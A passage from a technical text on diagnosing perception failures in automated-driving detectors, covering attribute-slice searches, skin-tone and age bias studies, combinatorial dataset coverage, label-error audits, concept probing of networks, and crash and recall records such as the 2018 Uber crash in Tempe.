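In Cityscapes, dark skin appears in all five top slices, but CLIP's label for it was correct only 55% of the time. CLIP may have given that label to people standing in shadow. If the network also tends to miss people in shadow, the two sets of errors are not independent, and part of the apparent effect of skin colour is an effect of light. The slice's 997 pedestrians are few enough for people to relabel, and an engineer should have this done before drawing a conclusion.

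### Subgroups with labels made by hand

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled the people in a standard test set as children or adults and compared 33 detection methods. All of the 24 best methods missed children more often, by about 7 percentage points on average. This agreement is weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be, because all the methods were tested on the same 40 or so children, who made up only 7% of the 589 people. The pictures also did not come from driving.

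*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) used far more data. Two annotators labelled 591 children and 19,524 adults in four driving datasets. Eight detectors missed an average of 46.6% of the children and 26.9% of the adults, and all eight did worse on children.

The first version of the paper reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. King's College London publicized the finding in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. But two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for almost all of the gap, which averaged 0.2 points for the other six. YOLOX and RetinaNet also had exactly the same miss rate for dark-skinned pedestrians, 38.78%, which is unlikely by chance and may point to an error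 in processing the results.

*Bias Behind the Wheel*, the retitled 2024 revision by Li and colleagues, reports a skin-tone gap of 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. The age gap remained, at 20.14 points. The skin-tone result may not hold for all detectors. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found a skin-tone disparity on BDD100K that neither time of day nor occlusion explained.

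Searching pairs of attributes can find weaknesses that searching one attribute at a time would miss. In the first version, the overall difference between men and women was 1.1 points and not significant. There was practically no difference by day, but at night the detectors missed women 3.5 points more often than men.

The age gap is the most solid of these findings, but it does not show whether the insufficiency lies in the inputs, the data or the model. Children appear smaller in the image, and Li and colleagues found that missed pedestrians tend to have smaller boxes. Children are also rare in the data. To check whether this imbalance affected the result, the team discarded up to 80% of the adults from the test data, and the gap persisted. A shortage of children in the training data could still be the cause.

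Comparing children with adults whose bounding boxes are the same height would help separate these explanations. If the gap disappeared, size would be the cause, and adding more pictures of children might help little unless the network also got better at handling small objects. If the gap persisted, a shortage of children in the training data would be more plausible. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) makes a similar comparison for posture. It automatically labels leg position, elbow position, body orientation and hidden joints, and examines whether differences between the groups remain after accounting for pedestrian size.

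### Letting language models name the attributes

An expert's list of attributes is short and reflects what that expert expects. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), first released as DebugAgent, uses a language model that can also read images to write the list. It asks the model what makes the task difficult and shows it pairs of images from the dataset so that it can name the differences. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole. The model then tags every image with a value for each attribute.

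The number of tag combinations grows rapidly with the number of attributes. The search starts with single tags and adds one at a time. Adding a tag never makes a slice larger, so once a slice has fewer than ten images, the program can skip every narrower version of it. It cannot use error rates in the same way, because they may rise or fall as a slice narrows. Chen and colleagues report that their search is 510 times faster than trying every combination.

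The system also proposes slices that do not occur in the validation set, for example by substituting one tag for another. The performance of image classifiers fell by up to 64.6% on these predicted slices. Few of the other methods attempt to look beyond the available test results, but this system still depends on the language model to propose the relevant tag.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, argue that tags are the wrong format for many weaknesses. "Bicycle" and "occluded" do not express that a person is standing in front of the bicycle, and no simple tag captures a dumpster that looks like a truck. Their method, developed at Apple, tests whole sentences instead:

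1. A language model proposes hypotheses, some from general knowledge and some from descriptions of objects in the dataset.
2. A vision-language model gives each object a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a hypothesis.
3. The program keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

The third step is meant to filter out hypotheses that the model has matched to the wrong objects. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. This is surprising because distance was among the strongest factors for the camera detectors that Kuznietsov and colleagues studied. The vision-language model may estimate distance poorly, in which case the filter wrongly rejected a real weakness.

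To compare methods, the team had experts define 21 weak slices for object detectors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these and to a similar set for segmentation. The images came from everyday scenes, faces and the KITTI driving dataset. With the new method, 73% of the ten highest-ranked objects for each slice belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2. The new method produced 102 hypotheses, and another language model judged 74% of them to be related to an expert's slice. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% were judged related.

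The team also retrained a detector with extra weight on one of the slices, bicycles partly hidden by a person, and its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%. Ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images reached only 28.6%.

### Named attributes or learned features

A search over named attributes can miss failures on stop signs washed out by a car's own headlights. If nobody has named reflection as an attribute, these failures fall into broader slices such as "night" or "within 50 metres". If 1% of signs at night are washed out and the detector misses all of them, the miss rate for night rises by about one percentage point. The search would probably not flag that, and if it did, the team would film more signs at night without knowing that the angle of the headlights matters.

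A method based on learned features has a better chance, because pale, featureless octagons look alike and could form a cluster. But someone would have to recognise the reflection in the pictures, and the students' descriptions suggest that people often get this wrong. CLIP's embeddings might also group the images by street or sky colour.

Named attributes are a better basis for a safety argument than learned features. The results use the same terms as the operational design domain, so a vehicle team can restrict the system's use or order specific data, and an assessor can check the labels. Learned features are more useful for extending the list of attributes. An engineer who looks at a cluster and suspects that reflection is the cause can add it as an attribute, label the test set and check whether that slice is weak. Gannamaneni and colleagues likewise expect the other methods to complement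 theirs once those methods produce better descriptions.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of this combination. Of the ten highest-ranked objects, 62% were correct with hypotheses from general knowledge alone, 21% with hypotheses from the dataset alone, and 73% with both. The dataset therefore contributed useful hypotheses that general knowledge had missed. The benchmark cannot be used to measure how far this benefit extends to weaknesses that no expert has recognised, because the team replaced all detector errors outside the experts' slices with correct answers.

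Both approaches also depend on what the test set contains. Zhang and colleagues could not confirm the hypothesis "cars occluded severely by trees" because there were too few examples. Engineers therefore have to examine the dataset too.

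## Direct inspection of the dataset and the network

An engineer who suspects a particular cause can look for it directly. If a detector misses stop signs in heavy rain, the engineer can count the training images with heavy rain and check their labels, or look inside the network to see whether it still responds to the sign. Finding a gap in the data does not prove that it causes the misses, so engineers also need to change the data or the network and measure the effect.

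### Requirements on the data

Hawkins sets requirements on the stop-sign dataset under four headings: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. The example uses about 52,000 images of traffic signs from German roads. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, use the same headings for a car that must stop at pedestrian crossings in the UK. They checked their requirements against JAAD, a public collection of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe.

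| Heading | Example of a requirement | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Crossings must be of a type found on UK roads | JAAD has no pelican crossings, a common British type with signals |
| Completeness | Images must cover all distances at which the car has to decide, here up to 50 metres | Most pedestrians in JAAD are much closer |
| Balance | Every type of traffic sign must have the same number of images | Signs warning of particular animals were rare, so the developers merged them into one class |
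| Accuracy | Each box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% too large in any dimension | JAAD's documentation does not say how anyone checked the boxes |

Merging the animal signs into one class is a questionable remedy. The new class has enough images, but each sign is as rare as before, and the detector can no longer distinguish between them.

Completeness is the hardest requirement to check. Gauerhof and colleagues ask for a "sufficient range" of weather, pedestrians and occlusion without giving a number, so a team could argue over whether almost any dataset is sufficient. Hawkins asks for images of every viable combination of six features. With four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, there are 1,728 combinations. The dataset has 43 classes of sign, so one image per combination and class would take 74,304 images,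 more than the dataset contains. Some combinations are not viable, but the rest would still need far more than one image each.

Hawkins describes a simpler check. The developers count how often each feature occurs, find too few images with heavy rain, and add synthetic ones. Counting features separately does not show whether any image contains both heavy rain and a half-hidden sign.

Gauerhof and colleagues also trained a detector on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a range of confidence thresholds. The rate was 47% for unobstructed pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall and 8% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall. JAAD has few distant pedestrians, so a shortage of data could explain the difference, but so could the pedestrians' small size in the image.

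### Counting pairs of conditions

Combinatorial coverage measures a dataset's completeness against a target that a team can reach. Suppose engineers describe each image by five attributes with three values each, such as weather (clear, rain or fog) and time of day (day, dusk or night). There are 3⁵ = 243 full combinations. If the engineers require only that every pair of values from different attributes occurs somewhere in the dataset, they have 90 pairs to cover, because there are ten ways to choose two attributes and nine pairs of values for each choice.

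One image covers ten of these pairs. A foggy image at night covers "fog and night", and also pairs fog with the image's values for the other three attributes. The engineers need at least nine images, because any two attributes have nine pairs of values and an image can show only one of them. Eleven well-chosen images are enough to cover all 90 pairs.

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020) applied combinatorial testing at Bosch to a scene of a child running across a junction. Ten attributes, including street condition, shadows and the contrast between the child and the background, gave 11,520 combinations. A rule that wet or icy streets always reflect light removed 2,304 of them. The remaining combinations contained 321 pairs of attribute values, and a program covered all of these pairs with 21 test cases.

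The team's eight existing scenarios covered 175 pairs, or 54.5%, and fifteen more covered the rest. Choosing test cases at random was less efficient. Twenty-one random cases missed about 28 pairs on average, 50 missed about three, and even 100 sometimes missed one or two.

The method is also useful when engineers discover a new factor. In a model of roads and lanes with 1.8 trillion combinations, 420 test cases covered every pair of values. The team then added road friction as a factor with four levels. All the existing tests had assumed normal friction, and 63 new tests were enough to pair the other three levels with every value of the other factors. A team that identified fog as a new factor could extend its test set in the same way.

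Public datasets rarely come with such detailed descriptions, so for Cityscapes, a set of street scenes filmed from cars, Gladisch and colleagues recorded only which of 34 labelled classes appeared in each image. Pairing the classes, with each either present or absent, gives 2,244 possible pairs of values. The training images covered 89.8% of these pairs and the validation images 82.9%. Some gaps matter, such as the absence of tunnels from the validation set. Others are artefacts of the labelling. For example, the class for the camera car has the same value in every image, so half of its possible pairs can never occur.

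Covering pairs is reasonable for conventional software because, as Gladisch and colleagues note, studies have traced most faults to one parameter or a combination of two. It is less clear that neural networks behave this way. A detector might miss pedestrians only when it is night, they are wearing dark clothing and they are behind parked cars. The engineers could require coverage of every triple, and there are 270 triples in the five-attribute example.

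One image per pair is also very little evidence, since shifting an image by a few pixels can change a detector's output. Gladisch and colleagues acknowledge that a single combination may need many images, especially for training. Their method is best at finding combinations that a dataset lacks altogether, if the attributes are on the list.

### Errors in the labels

Even a well-chosen image is of limited use if its labels are wrong. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 images from the KITTI driving dataset. Several people searched each image for pedestrians and drew boxes around them. At least 11 people then judged whether each box contained a real human, and at least 11 judged what the person was doing. The probability that a box contained a pedestrian was the share of "human" answers multiplied by the share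 of "standing or walking" answers.

The original annotators marked 896 pedestrians. Under the team's default rules, they missed 228 others and drew inaccurate boxes for 156. Depending on the rules, between 18% and 49% of pedestrians had no adequate box. The 18% figure excludes very small and doubtful pedestrians, and regions that KITTI marks as "don't care", where the annotators deliberately left objects unlabelled.

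*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit by many of the same researchers, covered more types of object. The percentages below are relative to the number of original labels. "Clear objects" are at least 40 pixels tall and have a probability of at least 0.8.

| Dataset | Objects counted | Missing | Misplaced box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
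| KITTI | All | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI | Clear | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | All | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | Clear | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4% figure includes the "don't care" regions, so it is not really an error rate. The low rate for clear objects is reassuring about nearby road users but not about distant ones.

Missing labels harm training and testing in different ways. Training treats an unlabelled pedestrian as background, which lowers the network's confidence whenever it detects that person. In testing, a correct detection of an unlabelled pedestrian counts as a false positive. In the 2026 audit, the team took one detector's boxes that matched no KITTI label and ranked them by confidence. At the best threshold, 57% of these supposed false positives pointed to real label errors. This simple ranking worked better than three specialised methods for finding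 label errors.

Checking labels against a detector's output cannot reveal every error, because the detector proposes no boxes for objects it misses. In the 2025 audit, up to 66% of the label errors went undetected by every automatic method. Careful relabelling takes almost four minutes of annotators' time per box, but simplifying it can make the labels worse. When the team asked only "Is the object a pedestrian?", the answers introduced more errors than they removed.

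### Masking the lower half of pedestrians

Engineers can also inspect the network itself. Each layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the input matches the filter's pattern. If engineers know which pattern a map responds to, they can hide that pattern in the input and observe the effect.

In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) trained SqueezeNet, a small network, on CityPersons, a dataset of pedestrians in city streets. They looked for feature maps that responded to the lower body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in a test set of 383 images and compared the maps with and without the mask. A map counted as active for a pedestrian if its average value in the lower half of the bounding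 box exceeded its average over the whole image.

One map was active in 84.63% of cases without the mask and in 5.0% with it. The ten maps the team lists were active in 80% to 85% of cases without the mask and in 5% to 25% with it.

The figure of 5.0% may be wrong. The map is number 72 in its layer, and SqueezeNet's next step only places that layer's maps after 192 others, so the same map should reappear unchanged as number 264. The team also lists map 264, and its rate is identical without the mask but 25.0% with it. A fall from 85% to 25% would still be large.

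Burton and colleagues conclude that the network has learned features sensitive to particular body parts. Their result is good evidence that these maps respond to something in the lower half of the box, but weaker evidence that they respond to legs. A plain mask removes every edge and texture, so a map that responds to vertical edges of any kind would also stop responding. Masking the upper half, or an equally large piece of a wall, would have helped rule this out.

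The paper also mentions an "undue focus on lower body" as a weakness that ordinary tests can overlook. The activation rates do not establish this weakness, because the team does not report how many masked pedestrians the network still detected. The team chose these maps for their response to the lower body, and other maps may respond to heads and shoulders well enough to compensate.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* provides some of the missing evidence for other detectors trained on CityPersons. On average, their miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a joint in the lower body was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. These detectors therefore depend heavily on the lower body, but it is unclear whether the data or the networks are at fault. If most pedestrians in the training images have visible legs, then legs are a useful cue for any network trained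 on those images.

### Whether a network represents legs or eyes

Searching thousands of feature maps by hand for one that responds to legs is laborious, and the network may spread the information over many maps. Concept analysis handles both problems by training a small classifier to find the concept in the network's internal numbers. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bamberg, adapted an existing method called Net2Vec so that it works on modern object detectors:

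1. Engineers collect a few images and mark the pixels that belong to the concept, such as eyes.
2. They run the images through the detector and record the feature maps of one layer. If the layer has 500 maps, every position in the image now has 500 numbers.
3. They train a linear classifier to decide from these numbers whether a position belongs to an eye.
4. They test the classifier on new images, using the IoU between the predicted and the marked regions.

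The classifier gives position p a score between 0 and 1:

score(p) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(v · a(p) + b)))

Here a(p) is the list of numbers at that position, and v and b are the weights the classifier learns. The vector v represents the concept. Engineers can compare the vectors for different concepts to see, for instance, whether the network represents arms as more similar to legs than to wheels.

The classifier has to be simple. The original image contains all the information needed to find eyes, so a powerful classifier could learn to find them even if the detector had learned nothing about them. If a linear classifier succeeds, the detector has probably learned most of what is needed to find eyes.

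Schwalbe uses such classifiers to check rules like "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". If the classifier finds an eye where the detector reports no person or other obstacle, either the classifier or the detector is probably wrong. The rule uses fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth. In one common version, "if A then B" has the truth value min(1, 1 − a + b), where a and b are the truth values of A and B. If the eye scores 0.9 and the obstacle 0.2, the rule's truth value is 0.3, low enough to flag the image. The check needs no ground truth, so it can also run in the car. Schwalbe reports that the check uncovered a substantial number of errors. This rule would not help with a distant pedestrian whose eyes cover less than a pixel.

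A successful classifier shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* examines this difference in small models that answer questions about street scenes. The team used the CARLA simulator to generate sets of images that differed in only one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way the pedestrian faced. They trained linear classifiers on each layer and compared the results with the models' answers.

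The layers represented the presence of a pedestrian explicitly, but the classifiers could recover orientation only when the team kept the left and right halves of the image separate, and in some cases not even then. The team distinguishes perceptual failures, where a linear classifier cannot find the information in the model, from cognitive failures, where the classifier can find it but the model still answers wrongly. This distinction helps locate a problem within the network, but either kind of failure could come from poor training data or an unsuitable design.

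The classifier may also have learned to rely on the background. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, pasted objects onto new backgrounds and tested classifiers for more than 50 concepts in seven networks. Many of the classifiers depended on the background. For example, with Net2Vec, the IoU for street signs was 9.7% lower on road backgrounds than on random ones. The team calls the results on road scenes alarming, but the effect for people was small and inconsistent. Their IoU on road backgrounds was 2.3% lower with Net2Vec and 1.9% higher with a related method.

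The team suggests finding the source of such a bias by retraining the classifier on images with random backgrounds. If the bias disappears, it came from the images used to define the concept. If it remains, the network probably represents the object differently on different backgrounds.

### Neuron coverage

In conventional software, testers measure how much of the code their tests execute, since a test cannot reveal a fault in a line that never runs. Neuron coverage transfers the idea to networks:

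neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test image ÷ all neurons

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. If a network has 10,000 neurons and the test images activate 9,200 of them, coverage is 92%.

The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak. A line of code often does one identifiable job, which goes untested if the line is skipped. A network spreads its work over many neurons, most of which respond to ordinary images. Even an untrained network with random weights, which detects nothing, can reach high coverage on a modest number of varied images, so high coverage does not show that a network works.

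Coverage is also poor evidence that the test images would expose a fault. The SqueezeNet map that responds to the lower body counts as covered once the test images include one pedestrian with visible legs. Adding a hundred pedestrians behind parked cars, where the detector is likely to fail, might not raise coverage. Images of random noise might raise it, even though they don't test how the detector performs on the road.

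Neuron coverage may still have a limited use in flagging images for inspection, such as a new batch that activates neurons no earlier image did. But it does not credibly predict faults, and a safety argument should not count it as evidence that a detector will find pedestrians.

### Telling a data problem from a model problem

Inspection can confirm that JAAD contains few distant pedestrians, but finding out whether this shortage causes the misses takes an experiment. The simplest one is a learning curve. Engineers train the same network on increasing amounts of data and measure the miss rate on a fixed test set. Two invented results for distant pedestrians show how to read it:

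| Distant pedestrians in training | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, first detector | 48% | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Miss rate, second detector | 48% | 44% | 43% | 43% |

The first detector is still improving, so more data should help. The second has levelled off, so the engineers should look at its miss rate on the training images. If it also misses about 40% of those, it cannot fit the data it has. The network may be too weak, the labels may contradict one another, or the pixels may not contain enough information. If it misses only 3% of the training images, it can fit them but does not generalise to the test images, which may differ in some way. For example, if all the training images come from one city, images from elsewhere might help, but more from the same city would not.

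Targeted retraining tests a narrower suspicion. If engineers suspect that occlusion by parked cars is the problem, they add images of it to the training set and check whether the retrained network misses fewer objects. For comparison, they retrain another network with the same number of randomly chosen images, since most of the gain may come from extra data of any kind, as it did with HUDD and SAFE. They should also train each network several times, because results vary with the random starting weights.

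A third experiment is to keep the data fixed and change the network. If one design misses distant pedestrians and another detects them after the same training, the first design is at least part of the problem. If several designs fail in the same way, the data are the most likely cause.

In their 2026 audit, Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors on KITTI against both the original and the corrected labels. The scores are average precision in per cent, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

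| Detector | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 |

The networks are the same in both columns, so the differences come entirely from the test labels. The gap between RT-DETR-L and Faster R-CNN is 0.6 points with the corrected labels. With the original labels, RT-DETR-L appears 13 points better, which could lead an engineer to overestimate how much the design matters.

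The first three detectors have quite different designs, but all were trained on KITTI's original labels, and all ended up at about 27. This suggests that they learned to ignore the kinds of object that the original annotators left out. Penquitt and colleagues also suspect a bias towards the original training data. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description and was not fine-tuned on KITTI, improved by about 10 points. The team thinks many of this detector's supposed false positives were real objects without labels.

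The comparison is inconclusive because Grounding DINO differs from the others in design and training data. Two other detectors of the same type still scored below 27 with the corrected labels. Retraining the first three on corrected labels would be a more direct test. If their scores rose sharply, that would mean the old training labels had caused the low scores.

Engineers can also work backwards from an individual miss to the training images that contributed to it. In principle, they could remove one training image at a time, retrain, and see whether the miss disappears, but this would take far too long. A common shortcut uses gradients, which describe how the error on an image changes as the weights change. A training step on image A moves the weights against A's gradient, so the error on a test image B changes by approximately

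change in error on B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

where g_A and g_B are the two gradients and η is the step size. If g_A = (2, −1), g_B = (−1, 1) and η = 0.01, the product of the gradients is −3, and training on A raises the error on B by about 0.03.

Suppose B shows a distant pedestrian whom the detector missed, and A shows a similar pedestrian without a label. Training on A lowers the detector's confidence for such pedestrians, while detecting the one in B requires raising it, so the gradients point in roughly opposite directions. Adding up these effects over training gives a ranking of the most harmful images. The ranking is approximate because real networks have millions of weights and the gradients change constantly. Engineers should therefore correct the labels at the top of the list, retrain, and check whether this helps more than correcting the same number of randomly chosen labels.

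### When the two causes cannot be separated

Data and model often act together. To see this, engineers can combine two of the experiments and train both an old and a new network on both old and new data. These are invented miss rates for distant pedestrians:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | 30% | 29% |
| New network | 28% | 9% |

Neither new data nor a new network does much alone, but together they remove most of the misses. This could happen if the old network shrinks its images so much that distant pedestrians vanish, and the old data contain too few distant pedestrians for any network to learn from. An engineer who tried only one change would see little improvement and blame whichever part was left unchanged. In other cases, either change alone brings the miss rate down to 10%. Arguing about the real cause is then pointless, and the team can choose the cheaper remedy.

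For rare conditions, the test set may be too small to compare remedies. If it contains 20 wheelchair users and retraining reduces the misses from 12 to 8, the improvement could easily be due to chance, so the engineers need more test images first. Even a very large test set will not reveal an error that the training and test labels share, such as leaving out everyone beyond 60 metres.

A network may also have weaknesses that come from data used in earlier training. To save time, the developers in Hawkins's example start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, including its learned weights. If the stop-sign detector inherits a weakness from that network, the weakness came from the truck's training images, but the new team will find it in the model and may not have access to those images. The team could train the same design from random weights on its own data and see whether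 the weakness persists. That would take more computing time, and the new network might do worse simply because it was trained on fewer images.

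## What road records and statistics say about unknown conditions

Developers choose the images used to train and test a network, so those images may not include every condition a car encounters on the road. Crash reports, recalls and regulators' investigations can reveal conditions that earlier analysis missed. These records are sparse and often leave out the cause, so engineers also use statistics to estimate how much they have not yet seen.

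### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software had classified her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

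| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
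| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions and usually treated the object as stationary. If the class then stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software predicted that the object would follow its lane. Neither prediction fits a person walking across the road.

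At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact. Within the software's braking limits (7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³), it needed about 42 metres to stop. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 22 metres remained. It then suppressed braking for one second, under a rule Uber had introduced because of concern about false alarms, and after that it planned only a gradual slowdown.

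The logs show no sensor or system failure, so this was a functional insufficiency. According to NTSB, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". At least part of the cause was therefore at the input level. It was hardly an unknown unknown, though, because someone had thought of people crossing away from crosswalks. The software could predict a crossing path for them, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and here that classification failed.

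The changes in classification are harder to assign to a level. They may reflect a gap in the specification, since the software had classes for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and a person walking beside a bicycle does not fit neatly into any of them. But too few training examples of people pushing bicycles at night, or a weak classifier, could have produced the same log.

The rules for discarding positions and suppressing braking fall outside the three levels because they concern what the rest of the software does with a classification. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. It also made the car brake as hard as its limits allow when it can no longer avoid a collision. Both changes reduce the harm from a wrong classification but don't make a wrong classification less likely.

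NTSB's official probable cause is instead the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. An engineer who searched accident records by probable cause would find this crash under driver distraction.

### Fog, glare and smoke

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating that software since October 2024.

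NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to recognise common conditions such as glare, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Glare, fog and dust are familiar triggering conditions, so the open question is where the insufficiency lies. In March 2026, the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which according to NHTSA (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks about all three levels:

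- At the input level, it asks which conditions of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise.
- At the data level, it asks how many training, validation and test examples contain fog, glare or airborne dust.
- At the model level, it asks for the algorithms, their thresholds, and the numbers of correct and false alarms.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. The answers could help show whether the cameras lose the necessary information before a network processes the image. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. By 5 December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

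Even a complete reply would have a gap, because Tesla can list only the unrecognised conditions that it knows about.

The clearest perception recall of 2026 covers software that the robotaxi company Zoox had used on public roads since 23 April. The software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly near active emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The recall affects 105 vehicles, and NHTSA acknowledged it on 16 July in *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026).

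Here the software should recognise the smoke itself. From the description of the defect, the insufficiency could lie at the input level, if the developers defined outputs only for solid objects, or in the data, if they defined an output for smoke but collected too few examples.

### What the records leave out

Near misses are the largest omission from these crash records. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) describes the federal reporting rules for driver assistance. A manufacturer must report a crash if the system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact and the crash either hurt or killed someone or required a vehicle to be towed. If the camera misses a pedestrian but the driver brakes in time, the manufacturer has nothing to report. A triggering condition can therefore appear in these records only after it causes harm.

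Even when a crash is reported, the report may contain little detail. Lambert, writing for the trade publication Electrek, found that Tesla had blacked out the description of events in 99.9% of its reports. Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. Outsiders can still learn the place, month and speed of a Tesla crash, but not what was in the cameras' view.

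Recall notices can also leave out the cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator. One of its empty cars encountered an impassable flooded road on 20 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymo cars in freeway construction zones. In both reports, the "Description of the cause" field is blank. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on 30 November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An engineer cannot tell from that behaviour alone whether a network missed the officer's signal or later software handled it wrongly.

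Manufacturers may not always know which crashes involved their driving systems. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

Crash counts also have to be compared with distance driven. Nine crashes in poor visibility could be many or few, depending on how far FSD had driven in such conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but that mileage is not broken down by visibility.

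### From a test sample to the road

A test set avoids some of these problems because its size is known and its failures come with images. But engineers have to justify applying the result to roads they have not tested. Burton and colleagues describe what this justification requires in the 2019 paper that also describes the feature-map experiment with masked pedestrians.

They treat the safety requirement as a contract. For every input that meets certain assumptions, such as "pedestrians may be partly hidden", the network's output must satisfy a guarantee, such as "the pedestrian is detected". Because no one can expect a network to manage this every time, the contract sets a minimum probability. A test on a sample supports the contract if this implication holds:

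score on the sample > test target ⇒ Pr(guarantee holds in the whole domain) > required probability

A high score establishes only the left side. To justify the implication, the safety case has to support four further claims, and Burton and colleagues find that ordinary test datasets have weaknesses under all of them:

- The sample can expose the relevant faults. A dataset gives an overall score, which may hide a specific weakness such as excessive reliance on visible legs.
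- The sample represents the domain. Test data probably share the biases of the training data, and even a representative sample may lack rare, critical cases.
- The test target is related to performance on the road. Realistic images help, but the lenses and image filters in the car may differ from those used to collect the data.
- The result extends to the whole domain, including failures with unknown causes. The size and distribution of the dataset limit how strong a claim it can support.

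The last claim is the one that concerns unknown unknowns, and the paper offers no general way to establish it. It concludes that existing techniques provide only limited evidence for a safety case. (Believed equivalence avoids this difficulty by claiming nothing about inputs that nobody has tested.)

The contract also needs a probability distribution, which the paper's formula leaves implicit. A failure rate depends on the mix of test images, so engineers should sample the images at random from the driving they want to make a claim about. If they can, a simple calculation also covers failures with unknown causes.

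### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a detector misses each stop sign with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it detects n signs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

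p ≈ 3 ÷ n

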